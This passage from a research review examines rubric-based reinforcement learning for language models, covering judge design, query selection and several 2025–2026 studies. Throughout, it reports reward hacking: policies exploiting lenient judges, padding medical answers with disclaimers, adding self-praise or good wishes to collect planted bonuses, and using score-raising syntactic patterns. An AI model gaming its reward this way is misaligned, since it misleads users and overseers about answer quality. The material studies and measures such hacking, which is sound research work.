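In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria as written but change how and when the judge uses them. They assume that it's easier to recognize a good story than to write one. To test this, they had Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each write several stories for the same query and pick the best of its own through pairwise comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to ordinary ones more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

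The judge in training is a frozen copy of the initial model. For each criterion $m$, it compares every pair among the $G$ rollouts, and a rollout's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$R^{(m)}(q, o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} y^{(m)}_{i \succ j}$$

Here $y^{(m)}_{i \succ j}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ on that criterion, and 0 if not. If the judge ranks the four fever responses on their warning signs as C, A, B, D, the responses get rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in that order. When training later produces four responses that all list warning signs, a yes-or-no criterion gives them the same score, so the policy learns nothing more from it. The comparisons still give different rewards because the judge has to pick a winner each time, but those differences are noise if the responses are equally good.

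The average win rate in a group is always one half, so the training reward can't drift upward, even if the policy is hacking the reward. A trick that wins comparisons under the frozen judge will keep winning until every rollout uses it, and the reward curve won't show the change.

Training begins with a single criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With three criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and with all 13, each earlier criterion has a weight of 1/24. Motwani and colleagues chose the interval after training policies on single criteria. The policies kept improving on the criterion they were trained on, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

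Their analysis also says something about queries. It defines the gain from judging as the average improvement in quality when the judge picks the better of two responses, and splits it into two factors:

$$\text{Gap} = \mu \cdot \nu$$

The factor $\mu$ is the average difference in quality between two responses to the same query. The factor $\nu$ is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds chance, with more weight on pairs that differ a lot in quality. If two stories typically differ by 0.2 and the judge picks the better one 75% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. For small updates, the policy's improvement is proportional to this gap. Both factors can vary from query to query. If the policy always writes equally good stories for some query, $\mu$ is zero, and training on that query doesn't improve the policy even with a perfect judge.

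The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on short fiction. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the trained model beat the initial one 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained with a fixed rubric and absolute scores. With the fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate didn't consistently improve, and some stories ended up with stray symbols mid-sentence.

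Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the new model's story to the initial model's 70.5% of the time. This is unusually good evidence for the field, because no language model decided the result. It confirms that the stories improved, but not that the new method improved them more than the old one, because the annotators did not compare the new model with the fixed-rubric policy. Only language models have judged that comparison. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the new model beat the fixed-rubric policy 71.4% of the time.

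Motwani and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately, both on fiction and on HealthBench's queries. The HealthBench columns give improvements over the initial model, for the full benchmark and for the subset whose criteria several physicians had confirmed:

| Method | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench | HealthBench, confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | +8.3% | +7.5% |
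| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| New criteria over time, absolute scores | 55.7% | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Both changes | 73.9% | +14.6% | +25.4% |
| HealthBench's query-specific rubrics | not applicable | +13.5% | +10.5% |

On fiction queries, most of the improvement came from pairwise comparison, and adding criteria over time did not help without it. On health queries the result was the opposite. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can check fairly reliably whether an answer lists side effects, so absolute scores work well for health queries, but the judge has more trouble scoring a plot. If they are right, the best reward design depends on the queries.

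In the health experiment, 13 general criteria did slightly better than query-specific rubrics on the full benchmark and much better on the confirmed subset. This seems to contradict Gunjal and colleagues, who found that a generic rubric did much worse than query-specific ones. But the 13 criteria were built partly from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they were already adapted to the test.

The order of the criteria seemed to matter little on FictionBench, where three random orders gave win rates between 73.9% and 81.0%. On another writing benchmark, the same orders gave win rates between 51.4% and 72.1%. It's hard to tell whether order matters or the benchmark is just noisy. The method also takes a lot of compute. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs, so grading one query on all 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons.

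### DR Tulu and RubricHub

The rubrics for DR Tulu, an open model that searches the web and writes long reports, also change during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the first criteria from search results, then add new ones based on the policy's latest responses and the sources it had found. They dropped criteria that gave every rollout the same score and kept only those whose scores varied most. The changing rubrics raised the average benchmark score by up to two points over fixed rubrics written from search results. A similar rule could be used to drop queries whose rollouts all score the same.

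In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset of about 110,000 queries with rubrics. Several models draft criteria for each query, another step merges them, and a final step adds harder criteria by comparing two excellent responses, much as in *Chasing the Tail*. To test the rubrics, Li and colleagues kept the medical queries from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only the rubrics. This raised the HealthBench score of the trained model, Qwen3-14B-Base, from 47.7 to 62.1. Leaving out negative criteria also helped, which agrees with the odd result about pitfalls in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge's poor accuracy when grading such criteria.

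### Where the fixed queries came from

All five projects kept their query sets during RL, but most had already filtered them:

| Project | Training queries | Selection before training |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 5,000 each from a general set, a chatbot comparison site and a medical dataset; 1,147 on finance | Researchers picked the general set by hand and filtered the finance queries for quality |
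| Rezaei and colleagues | 1,500 general, 1,864 expert | Researchers chose general queries that were safe, broad in scope and "rubric-eligible" |
| Motwani and colleagues | 200 for fiction; HealthBench for health | The initial model wrote the fiction queries from existing short stories; no later filter reported |
| Shao and colleagues | About 5,000 from real users, 4,000 from *Rubrics as Rewards* | A language model scored the user queries from 1 to 5 |
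| Li and colleagues | About 110,000 from existing datasets | Cleaning removed abnormal lengths and formatting errors |

*Chasing the Tail* used the strictest filter for its general set. It excluded creative writing, open-ended requests, very simple questions and anything that needs expert knowledge. A query also had to have an objectively better response, so "Tell me a good bedtime story" would not qualify. These rules remove many of the queries on which a rubric is likely to work badly, so the results only show how well rubrics work on queries chosen to suit them.

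Such a filter may matter. Refining the rubrics raised the win rate by 8.4 points on the hand-picked general queries but by only 5.4 points on queries from the comparison site. However, each policy was tested on queries from the same source as its training queries, so the tests differed too. None of the five projects used a shared test to compare policies trained on filtered and unfiltered queries.

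### Why researchers leave the queries alone

The papers mostly treat the query set as a starting point and don't defend keeping it fixed. Some likely reasons can be inferred from what the researchers say about their data.

One reason to keep the queries fixed is that they are supposed to represent what people ask. Rezaei and colleagues describe their general queries as real requests that users agreed to share, and Shao and colleagues also collected queries from real users. Someone who wants to serve those users might see a rewritten query as a different task. But the filters have already changed which kinds of requests are included. *Chasing the Tail* leaves out creative writing, which Motwani and colleagues list among the most popular uses of language models. Training queries can also improve a model for its users without matching what those users ask. Mu and colleagues got better refusals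 by deliberately adding requests about self-harm.

Cost better explains why some of the work keeps its queries fixed. Li and colleagues say that good human-written rubrics are expensive, and the two datasets of Rezaei and colleagues contain about 49,000 human-written training criteria for 3,364 queries. If the parent's question changes from a five-year-old's fever to a newborn's, the advice about urgent care changes and someone has to revise the rubric. Cost matters less now that models write most rubrics. It hardly matters in the fiction experiments, because the same 13 criteria fit any story, so a new query would need no new rubric.

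Researchers also reuse one another's datasets. RubricHub includes the science queries that Gunjal and colleagues had matched to GPQA-Diamond, and it again reports scores on that test. Reusing data saves work, but later researchers may adopt an earlier team's choices without examining them.

The most convincing reason to keep the queries fixed is that it isolates the effect of the rubrics. Li and colleagues replaced only the rubrics and the score rose by 14 points, so the queries could not have caused the difference. Bai and colleagues reused one query set for the same reason. This is good experimental practice for a paper about rubrics, since changing the queries as well would have made the result harder to interpret.

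Comparing rubrics on a fixed set of queries ranks them only for those queries. For example, the results on fiction and health differ on whether pairwise comparison or gradually adding criteria matters more. A better rubric also can't make up for a query too vague to have clear criteria, which is the main objection to fixed queries in *QUBRIC*. Keeping the queries fixed makes rubric experiments trustworthy, but it has left the effect of the queries largely unmeasured.

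## Reward hacking with fixed queries: the Scale AI experiments

The work on better rubrics kept the queries fixed and changed the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, fixed both and changed only the judge, to find out how much of a rising reward is false and whether a more accurate judge solves the problem. A more accurate judge solves a good part of it, but even when they trained the model with their best judge, evaluators who had not seen the rubric found its responses worse than the original model's.

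### Two judges and a panel

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained in two pairs of runs, one on 12,519 medical queries and the other on 19,806 science queries, with rubrics from RubricHub. The runs in each pair differed only in the judge. One used GPT-4o-mini, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs much more to run. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice of weak judge because it is cheap and Gunjal and colleagues had also used it.

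Three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel. They graded the same responses on the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in the training reward. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues checked how often each candidate judge agreed with the panel's majority. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of criteria in both domains. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes favored the policy. It gave unearned credit on 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, so the same judge can be twice as lenient on one set of queries and rubrics as on another.

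The panel is only a stand-in for human experts. On a separate set of about 3,200 expert pass-or-fail labels per domain, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and failures. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both domains, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap may understate how much the two judges differ in training, because the labeled responses came from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained to score well with either judge.

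### The exploitation rate

A policy's reward can rise because its responses improve or because the judge makes more mistakes in its favor. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues tested a saved copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every 25 training steps on 300 queries held out from training. They looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of their weight that goes to criteria the whole panel rejects:

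$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose that at step 100 the judge gives the policy's answer about the feverish child credit only for asking how long the fever has lasted. At step 125 the answer also recommends fluids (weight 2) and adds the vague sentence about seeing a doctor "if you notice anything worrying", which the judge accepts as a list of warning signs (weight 3). The newly credited weight is 2 + 3 = 5. If all three panel models reject the vague sentence, the exploitation rate for this query is 3/5, or 60%.

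With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger models earned more reward from the panel.

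The 65% rate covers only newly credited criteria, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the total reward is false. The rate can rise because real improvements run out, but the number of false credits grew as well, so the shrinking denominator doesn't fully explain the rise. If the judge grades a criterion inconsistently, the same credit can also disappear and return, counting as new each time. The measure is cautious in one respect, because a single panel model can prevent a credit from counting as false.

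Training with the weak judge still improved the policy. In medicine, the reward computed from the panel's grades rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's reward kept rising until or nearly until the end of training, so anyone watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop earlier.

Results on HealthBench were similar, with different queries and rubrics and with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak run lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the scores they list give about 19%. They trained only one policy per setting, so a decline of about 1.5 points could be partly chance. The decline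 is more believable because the panel's reward also peaked midway through training.

### What the judges got wrong

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of judge error. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why the judge had been wrong, without mentioning the topic, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples below apply the groups to the fever query and are invented:

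| Judge error | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names a stiff neck and trouble breathing as warning signs | Names only a stiff neck |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6% | Says to seek urgent care if the child is hard to wake | Says to keep an eye on how alert the child is |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Says that aspirin is dangerous for children | Says to be careful with medicines |

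The judge was instructed to credit a criterion only if the response met all of its parts. Its most common specific error, at 33% of cases, was still to accept a response that met one required condition but missed another. Splitting compound criteria seems an obvious thing to try, though the paper doesn't test it.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but each of the three groups of errors made up nearly the same share for both judges and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect basic limits of grading by rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. They may be right, but the same two models described and sorted all the errors, which could make the errors look more alike than they are.

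In September 2026, Scale Labs announced rubric dropout, a remedy for training rewards that rise while quality falls. It is named after dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. Its developers describe it as a one-line change that adds almost no overhead.

### Deciding when to stop without a panel

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge. They give the current policy the query and the rubric and sample ten responses. The policy then assigns a probability to each response twice, once with the rubric in its instructions and once without. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric, minus the average with it.

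If a typical token has a log-probability of −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3, so the token is roughly 26% less likely without the rubric. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's answers to the query alone become more like the answers it would give if it could read the rubric.

In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked midway through training and then leveled off or fell. The step where the gap was closest to zero was always within 100 steps of the panel's best checkpoint. A developer could therefore track the gap during training and keep the checkpoint where it is closest to zero.

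Stopping at the right time helped modestly, at least by the panel's measure. For the three policy sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the best gap lost at most 0.13% of reward relative to the best checkpoint, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest.

The method works because these models already write well-graded answers when they can read the rubric. In medicine, the untrained policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the rubric, about twice the score of any weak-judge checkpoint without it. But if the rubric leaves out something important, answers written to satisfy it may leave that out too, and the gap will still shrink as the policy learns to imitate them. Something like this happened with the strong judge: the gap kept closing until the end of training, even as evaluators without the rubric came to prefer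 the original model.

### A correct judge and a worse response

That preference comes from a second comparison, on 500 medical queries, between the untrained model and the final checkpoint trained with the strong judge. The same panel judged each pair of responses with the rubric and again without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of queries when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

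The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the ratings on HealthBench's queries:

| Quality | Medical dataset, before RL | Medical dataset, after RL | HealthBench, before RL | HealthBench, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
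| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

A stronger judge reduced the drop in quality but did not eliminate it. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, where ratings fell least, the trained model beat the untrained one on only 37.6% of queries.

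The reversal depends partly on how the researchers instructed the judges. The rubric-free judges had no query-specific rubric, but they did have five general criteria, two of which, conciseness and relevance, count against padding. They were also told to score a response that lists many items with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one. That rule closely matches the difference between the trained and untrained models. It's reasonable for medical advice, but a judge without it might have preferred the untrained model less often. No human experts compared the two models' responses.

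Incomplete rubrics are a likely cause. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 queries. Presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, carried 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which check that the response avoids errors or other unwanted content, carried only 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

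During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Advice to consult a doctor is easy to add to almost any medical answer without improving the rest of it.

Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and they also grew in *QUBRIC*'s experiments when the policy trained on the original queries. To check whether this growth was related to meeting the presence criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each checkpoint's response with the average for the same query, because hard queries tend to have both low scores and many errors. Responses that met more presence criteria than usual for their query were longer (a correlation of 0.53), made more claims (0.44) and contained more false claims (0.20). However,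 the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of presence criteria met, which suggests that the average claim did not become less reliable.

These correlations can't prove that presence criteria caused the decline in quality. Mahmoud and colleagues leave the direct test, retraining with a different weight on presence criteria, to future work. In *Rubrics as Rewards* and *RubricHub*, models trained without negative criteria scored higher on HealthBench, which seems to be evidence against a causal effect. But HealthBench may not reveal much of the harm, because presence criteria make up 76% of its own weight.

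That imbalance also affects how to interpret HealthBench scores. With the strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose by about ten points, but the rubric-free judges rated its answers to HealthBench queries slightly worse overall than the untrained model's. Most of the rubric experiments so far rely at least partly on HealthBench, where a policy that has learned to cover more points will score well even if its answers are bloated.

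In the same table, the policy lost about a point of overall quality on the medical dataset, where its responses grew to 2.8 times their original length, and a quarter of a point on HealthBench, where they grew to 1.7 times. The habits it had learned were therefore stronger on the kind of query it had trained on. But Mahmoud and colleagues never trained two policies on different queries in the same domain, so their results don't show whether a better choice of queries would have prevented those habits.

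### Planting a bias in the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training environment that deliberately builds a known weakness into the grading, because in an ordinary run nobody knows in advance which weakness of the judge the policy will find. One judge grades the response on the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a specific irrelevant feature. The researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

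The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on queries from VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and separately on queries from HealthBench. Each run had a planted bias in the reward, a bonus for one of four features: particular words, praise of the response itself, a fixed format, or phrases that wish the user well. The table gives the step at which hacking began, defined as when the bonus was noticeably inflating the reward and the feature was common among the top-scoring responses. The number in parentheses is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones.

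| Planted bias | VerInstruct queries | HealthBench queries |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 (1.09) | 91 (0.91) |
| Self-praise | 478 (0.53) | 460 (0.57) |
| Fixed format | 301 (0.86) | no hacking |
| Good wishes | no hacking | 68 (1.02) |

Within each set of queries, hacking began earlier when the feature had a higher odds ratio. The researchers suggest that training on the task itself makes such a feature more common, so the policy soon comes across the bonus. Early self-praise mostly accompanied poor answers, so training would at first have discouraged it. The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs, and it doesn't hold exactly across the two sets, because the run with the highest odds ratio was not the first to start hacking.

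Once hacking had begun, its speed depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time, and hacking spread most slowly in the format run. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast hacking spread.

These runs give some evidence that queries affect hacking. The policy, judges and types of bias were the same for both sets of queries, but two of the four biases led to hacking on only one set. The researchers suspect that the features were too rare in the other set for the policy to find them in time. For example, good wishes fit naturally at the end of medical advice but would be odd in many instruction-following tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the queries, though, because the rubrics and planted words also differed between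 the two sets.

Some of the hacked policies did worse than the model they started from. Ordinary rubric training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The problem did not always show up on general benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained to praise itself on VerInstruct queries scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 scored by the policy trained without a planted bias.

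The paper also tests whether a language-model agent can find the start of hacking from the training logs alone. The agent compares early and late responses and runs its own analyses. Its estimates were off from the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined fixed samples one checkpoint at a time detected nothing in three of the six runs. Each run had a single strong planted bias, so the start of hacking would probably be harder to find in an ordinary run with several weak biases.

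### Judges that prefer AI-written papers

Judges can also generally prefer the way language models write. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a Meta paper, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 as both writers and judges. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's section to the human one in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for the section, the model's version scored higher every time.

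The rubrics made the problem worse because they rewarded a section for mentioning the paper's claims, methods and results, most of which a good introduction leaves for later. The models wrote what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper", which scored higher than a human-written section that omitted detail on purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same imbalance between presence and absence criteria in medicine, but here length can't explain it.

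Li and colleagues' remedy is to learn the rubrics from expert writing. One model writes rubrics by following a set of instructions, and another repeatedly revises those instructions so that the rubrics score the expert's section as far above the model-written one as possible. On held-out papers, the human sections scored an average of 4.2 points below the model-written ones before this process and 2.76 points above them after it. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the learned rubrics.

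The method assumes that the expert's version is better, so it could simply learn to recognize human writing. One check suggests that it learns more than that, because the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 for papers with high-quality writing and 0.37 for those with low-quality writing.

The first round of training made the policy worse in ways that its rubrics did not cover. On a scale where the human section scores 10, the policy rose from 8.1 to 11.0 on the rubrics it trained on. Li and colleagues then learned a second set of rubrics, aimed at what the trained policy still did worse than the experts. On this second set, the trained policy scored 7.0, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model. After another round of training on both sets, the policy scored 9.6 on a third set kept for testing, up from 8.4 before any training.

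A capable judge is still necessary. When Qwen3.5-27B itself graded stories and Wikipedia sections with learned rubrics, it kept rating the model's writing above the human's. Training with a much larger Qwen judge raised the policy's Wikipedia score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 on the same test.

According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, announced in September 2026 that they had "solved the AI slop problem", meaning the flood of low-quality AI writing. The human evidence for so broad a claim is limited to a few blind comparisons, all judged by people who worked on the method. They preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 on stories. Training also increased the average sentence length in the policy's stories from 13 words to 27, compared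 with 17 for the human writers.

The one change Li and colleagues made to the queries was to add a length limit. In early tests without one, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it. The final queries give a target word count and ask the model to stay within about 15% of it. This stops models from raising their scores by writing much longer sections, and it requires no change to the rubric or the judge, but the models then spend much of their reasoning counting words. The paper doesn't compare training with and without the limit, so we don't know how much it improved the trained policy.

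## Choosing queries by reward score: ByteDance's RLHF experiments

Mahmoud and colleagues kept the queries fixed, but researchers at ByteDance had already varied them in a large experiment. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added millions of queries to a training set, saw no improvement, and then looked for which queries were worth keeping. Their reward didn't come from rubrics, so the findings apply to rubric training only by analogy.

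The reward for some responses came from exact checks, such as unit tests for code. For the rest, a language model called a generative reward model compared the response with a reference and scored it from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning the two were equally good. In mathematics, the reference was a correct answer. For open-ended queries, Shen and colleagues sampled several responses from the SFT baseline and used the one that an ordinary preference model scored highest. Developers still use this kind of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a generative reward model that compares responses with a fixed reference and penalizes length.

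### Five million new queries and no improvement

The original set had one million queries on mathematics, coding, creative writing and other subjects. Shen and colleagues added five million more, mostly from open sources. (A figure caption gives six million new queries, but that is probably the total, because an appendix puts the whole set at about six million.) The smaller of their two models, with about 25 billion parameters, scored 37.7 on an internal test whether it was trained on the original set or the enlarged one. During training on the enlarged set, the score peaked near step 3,500 and then fell.

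*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar pattern with a 9-billion-parameter model and more than 200,000 queries. The reward rose steadily during training, while scores on most reasoning tests improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. Because the study followed runs over time and did not compare query sets of different sizes, it is weaker evidence about the number of queries than ByteDance's result.

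To find out what had gone wrong, Shen and colleagues looked at the rewards for the new queries. About 90% scored above 0.5, which would mean that the policy's responses were nearly always better than the references, even though these were the best of several sampled responses or, in mathematics, correct answers. The researchers read the high-scoring responses and found that many were worse than the references and contained syntactic patterns that raised the score. They found that this reward hacking was more common and severe at higher scores, but they don't report how many responses they read or how often they found hacking at each score level, so the strength of this relationship is unknown.

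### Keeping the lowest-scoring tenth

Their remedy is called Pre-PPO, after Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm they used. It has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the original and new queries together, as in the failed run.
2. Score the responses to the new queries with the generative reward model.
3. Normalize the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing.
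4. Keep the 10% of new queries with the lowest normalized scores, add them to the original million, and train again.

The third step matters because some domains get higher scores than others. Suppose creative writing averages 0.80 and mathematics 0.55. A score of 0.65 is then unusually low for a story, while 0.60 is above average for a math problem. Ranking by raw score would keep the math problem first because its score is lower, but normalizing reverses the order.

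Ten percent of the five million new queries is about 500,000. To save compute, Shen and colleagues selected queries with only the 25-billion-parameter model and reused that selection for a model with about 150 billion parameters.

They also changed the order of training, starting the policy on coding queries alone, then adding a growing share of mathematics, and finally training on every domain. Coding comes first because unit tests are hard to hack. Shen and colleagues wanted the policy to reach its best performance on open-ended queries before hacking set in there. They also suspect that learning broad differences between responses too early makes subtle ones harder to learn later, and exact checks are good at picking out the subtle ones.

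### What the two changes achieved

The table gives overall scores on two internal tests. The second test is harder and shares some queries with the first. The baseline is the same model trained with PPO on the original million queries.

| Model and test | Baseline | Pre-PPO alone | Pre-PPO and coding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion parameters, first test | 37.7 | shown only as a curve | 38.8 |
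| 25 billion parameters, harder test | 23.9 | not reported | 25.1 |
| 150 billion parameters, first test | 49.7 | not reported | 50.8 |
| 150 billion parameters, harder test | 34.0 | 35.1 | 35.4 |

The gains are small but consistent. For the larger model on the harder test, the score for science and mathematics improved most, from 28.0 to 31.9, and coding rose from 48.5 to 50.7. Scores for knowledge and instruction following barely changed. Shen and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the first test, so the results on the harder test are a little more trustworthy. Because the table compares only these checkpoints, it shows each policy's peak performance but not whether the policy later declined.

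Pre-PPO accounts for 1.1 points of the larger model's 1.4-point gain. Training on coding first added 0.3 points overall, and more in coding and science. The smaller model, when trained on coding first, passed the baseline's best coding score within 1,000 steps, which is not surprising because it had trained on little else by then.

With Pre-PPO alone, the smaller model matched the baseline until about step 2,000, then kept improving until step 4,000 while the baseline leveled off. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected queries resist reward hacking. The same pattern would also appear if the queries were harder and the policy took longer to learn all it could from them.

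Human annotators gave the larger model an overall score of 67.6, compared with 64.4 for its baseline (p = 0.01). Its scores in science and mathematics also improved significantly. Creative writing matters more for a claim about reward hacking because its reward was the least reliable, but the 2.5-point gain there could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The annotators also noticed more problems with how code was displayed. They judged only the two changes combined, so we can't tell from their scores what effect Pre-PPO had by itself.

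Shen and colleagues also rank the rewards by resistance to hacking. On tasks with exact checks, test scores rose throughout training. When the reward model compared responses with a correct answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. When the preference model picked the reference, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell. This order is what one would expect, but each reward was used on different tasks, so part of the difference may come from the tasks, such as coding versus creative writing. A cleaner test would be to train on the same math problems twice, once with the correct answer as the reference and once with a sampled response.

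### Does a low score make a query harder to hack?

Shen and colleagues describe low-scoring queries as more challenging and less susceptible to hacking. But a low score can have several causes. Suppose the policy's answer to the parent's question about fever scores 0.3. The question may be difficult, or the policy may be weak on children's health and have plenty of room to improve. The reference may also be flawed. If the preference model picked a long, flattering answer as the reference, a plain and accurate answer could score lower. Or the parent may refer to a photo of a rash that the dataset doesn't include, so nobody could answer well. Training on a difficult query can help the policy, but training with a flattering reference would teach it to flatter, and training on a query with a missing photo might teach it to make up details about the rash.

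The selection also partly guarantees its own result. Hacked responses score high, so discarding the high-scoring queries discards most of those the policy has already learned to hack. The scores probably come from a policy that RL had already changed, since an ordinary response from the SFT baseline should usually lose to the best of several responses. The remaining queries may be resistant to hacking, or the policy may not have found their weaknesses yet. Telling which is true would require reading the responses to those queries after the second run, and Shen and colleagues don't report doing so.

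As controls, the researchers compared the selected set with the original queries and with the full enlarged set, and they tried other cutoffs. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new queries did worse than keeping 10%, so adding more data was not enough. But they didn't try a random 10% or the highest-scoring 10%. If half a million random queries had also raised the evaluation score by a point, the benefit would have come from adding a modest number of new queries, whatever their reward scores.

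ByteDance doesn't report repeated runs either. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), its report on a later model, notes that two RL runs of a reasoning model can differ by up to 10 points. The variation in the RLHF experiments was probably much smaller, because the gains are similar for both models and on both tests, but a one-point difference still needs a repeated run to confirm it.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues put back the mathematical and logical queries that Pre-PPO had excluded, and performance still improved slightly. A high score is therefore little reason to exclude a query when the reference is a correct answer. They conclude that the harm came from open-ended queries, such as creative writing and role-play, whose responses differed a lot from one another. If so, Pre-PPO helps because it removes high-scoring open-ended queries, which are also the queries for which developers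 need rubrics.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, ran the missing comparison for RLVR. They trained models on a tenth of the available problems, either the hardest, the easiest, a middle group or a random sample, for the same number of steps each time. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on grade-school math rose by 39 points with the hardest problems, 35 with random ones, 24 with the middle group and 8 with the easiest. The hardest tenth beat the random tenth for all three models on both tasks, by 1 to 15 points, although on one task a tenth was only about a dozen problems.

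This supports Pre-PPO as a way to find useful queries but not the explanation about hacking. Pikus and colleagues checked final answers exactly and did not measure hacking, and training on the hardest problems still worked best. They attribute the advantage to the rewards on those problems, which kept differing between rollouts for longer. Hard queries could have helped ByteDance's models for a similar reason.

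Other RLVR studies disagree about whether difficulty protects against hacking. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found shortcuts mostly on medium and hard tasks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on many hard problems made a model worse, often because it earned rewards with spurious solutions. However, *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured less hacking on the harder of two coding benchmarks.

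### Later filters, with and without rubrics

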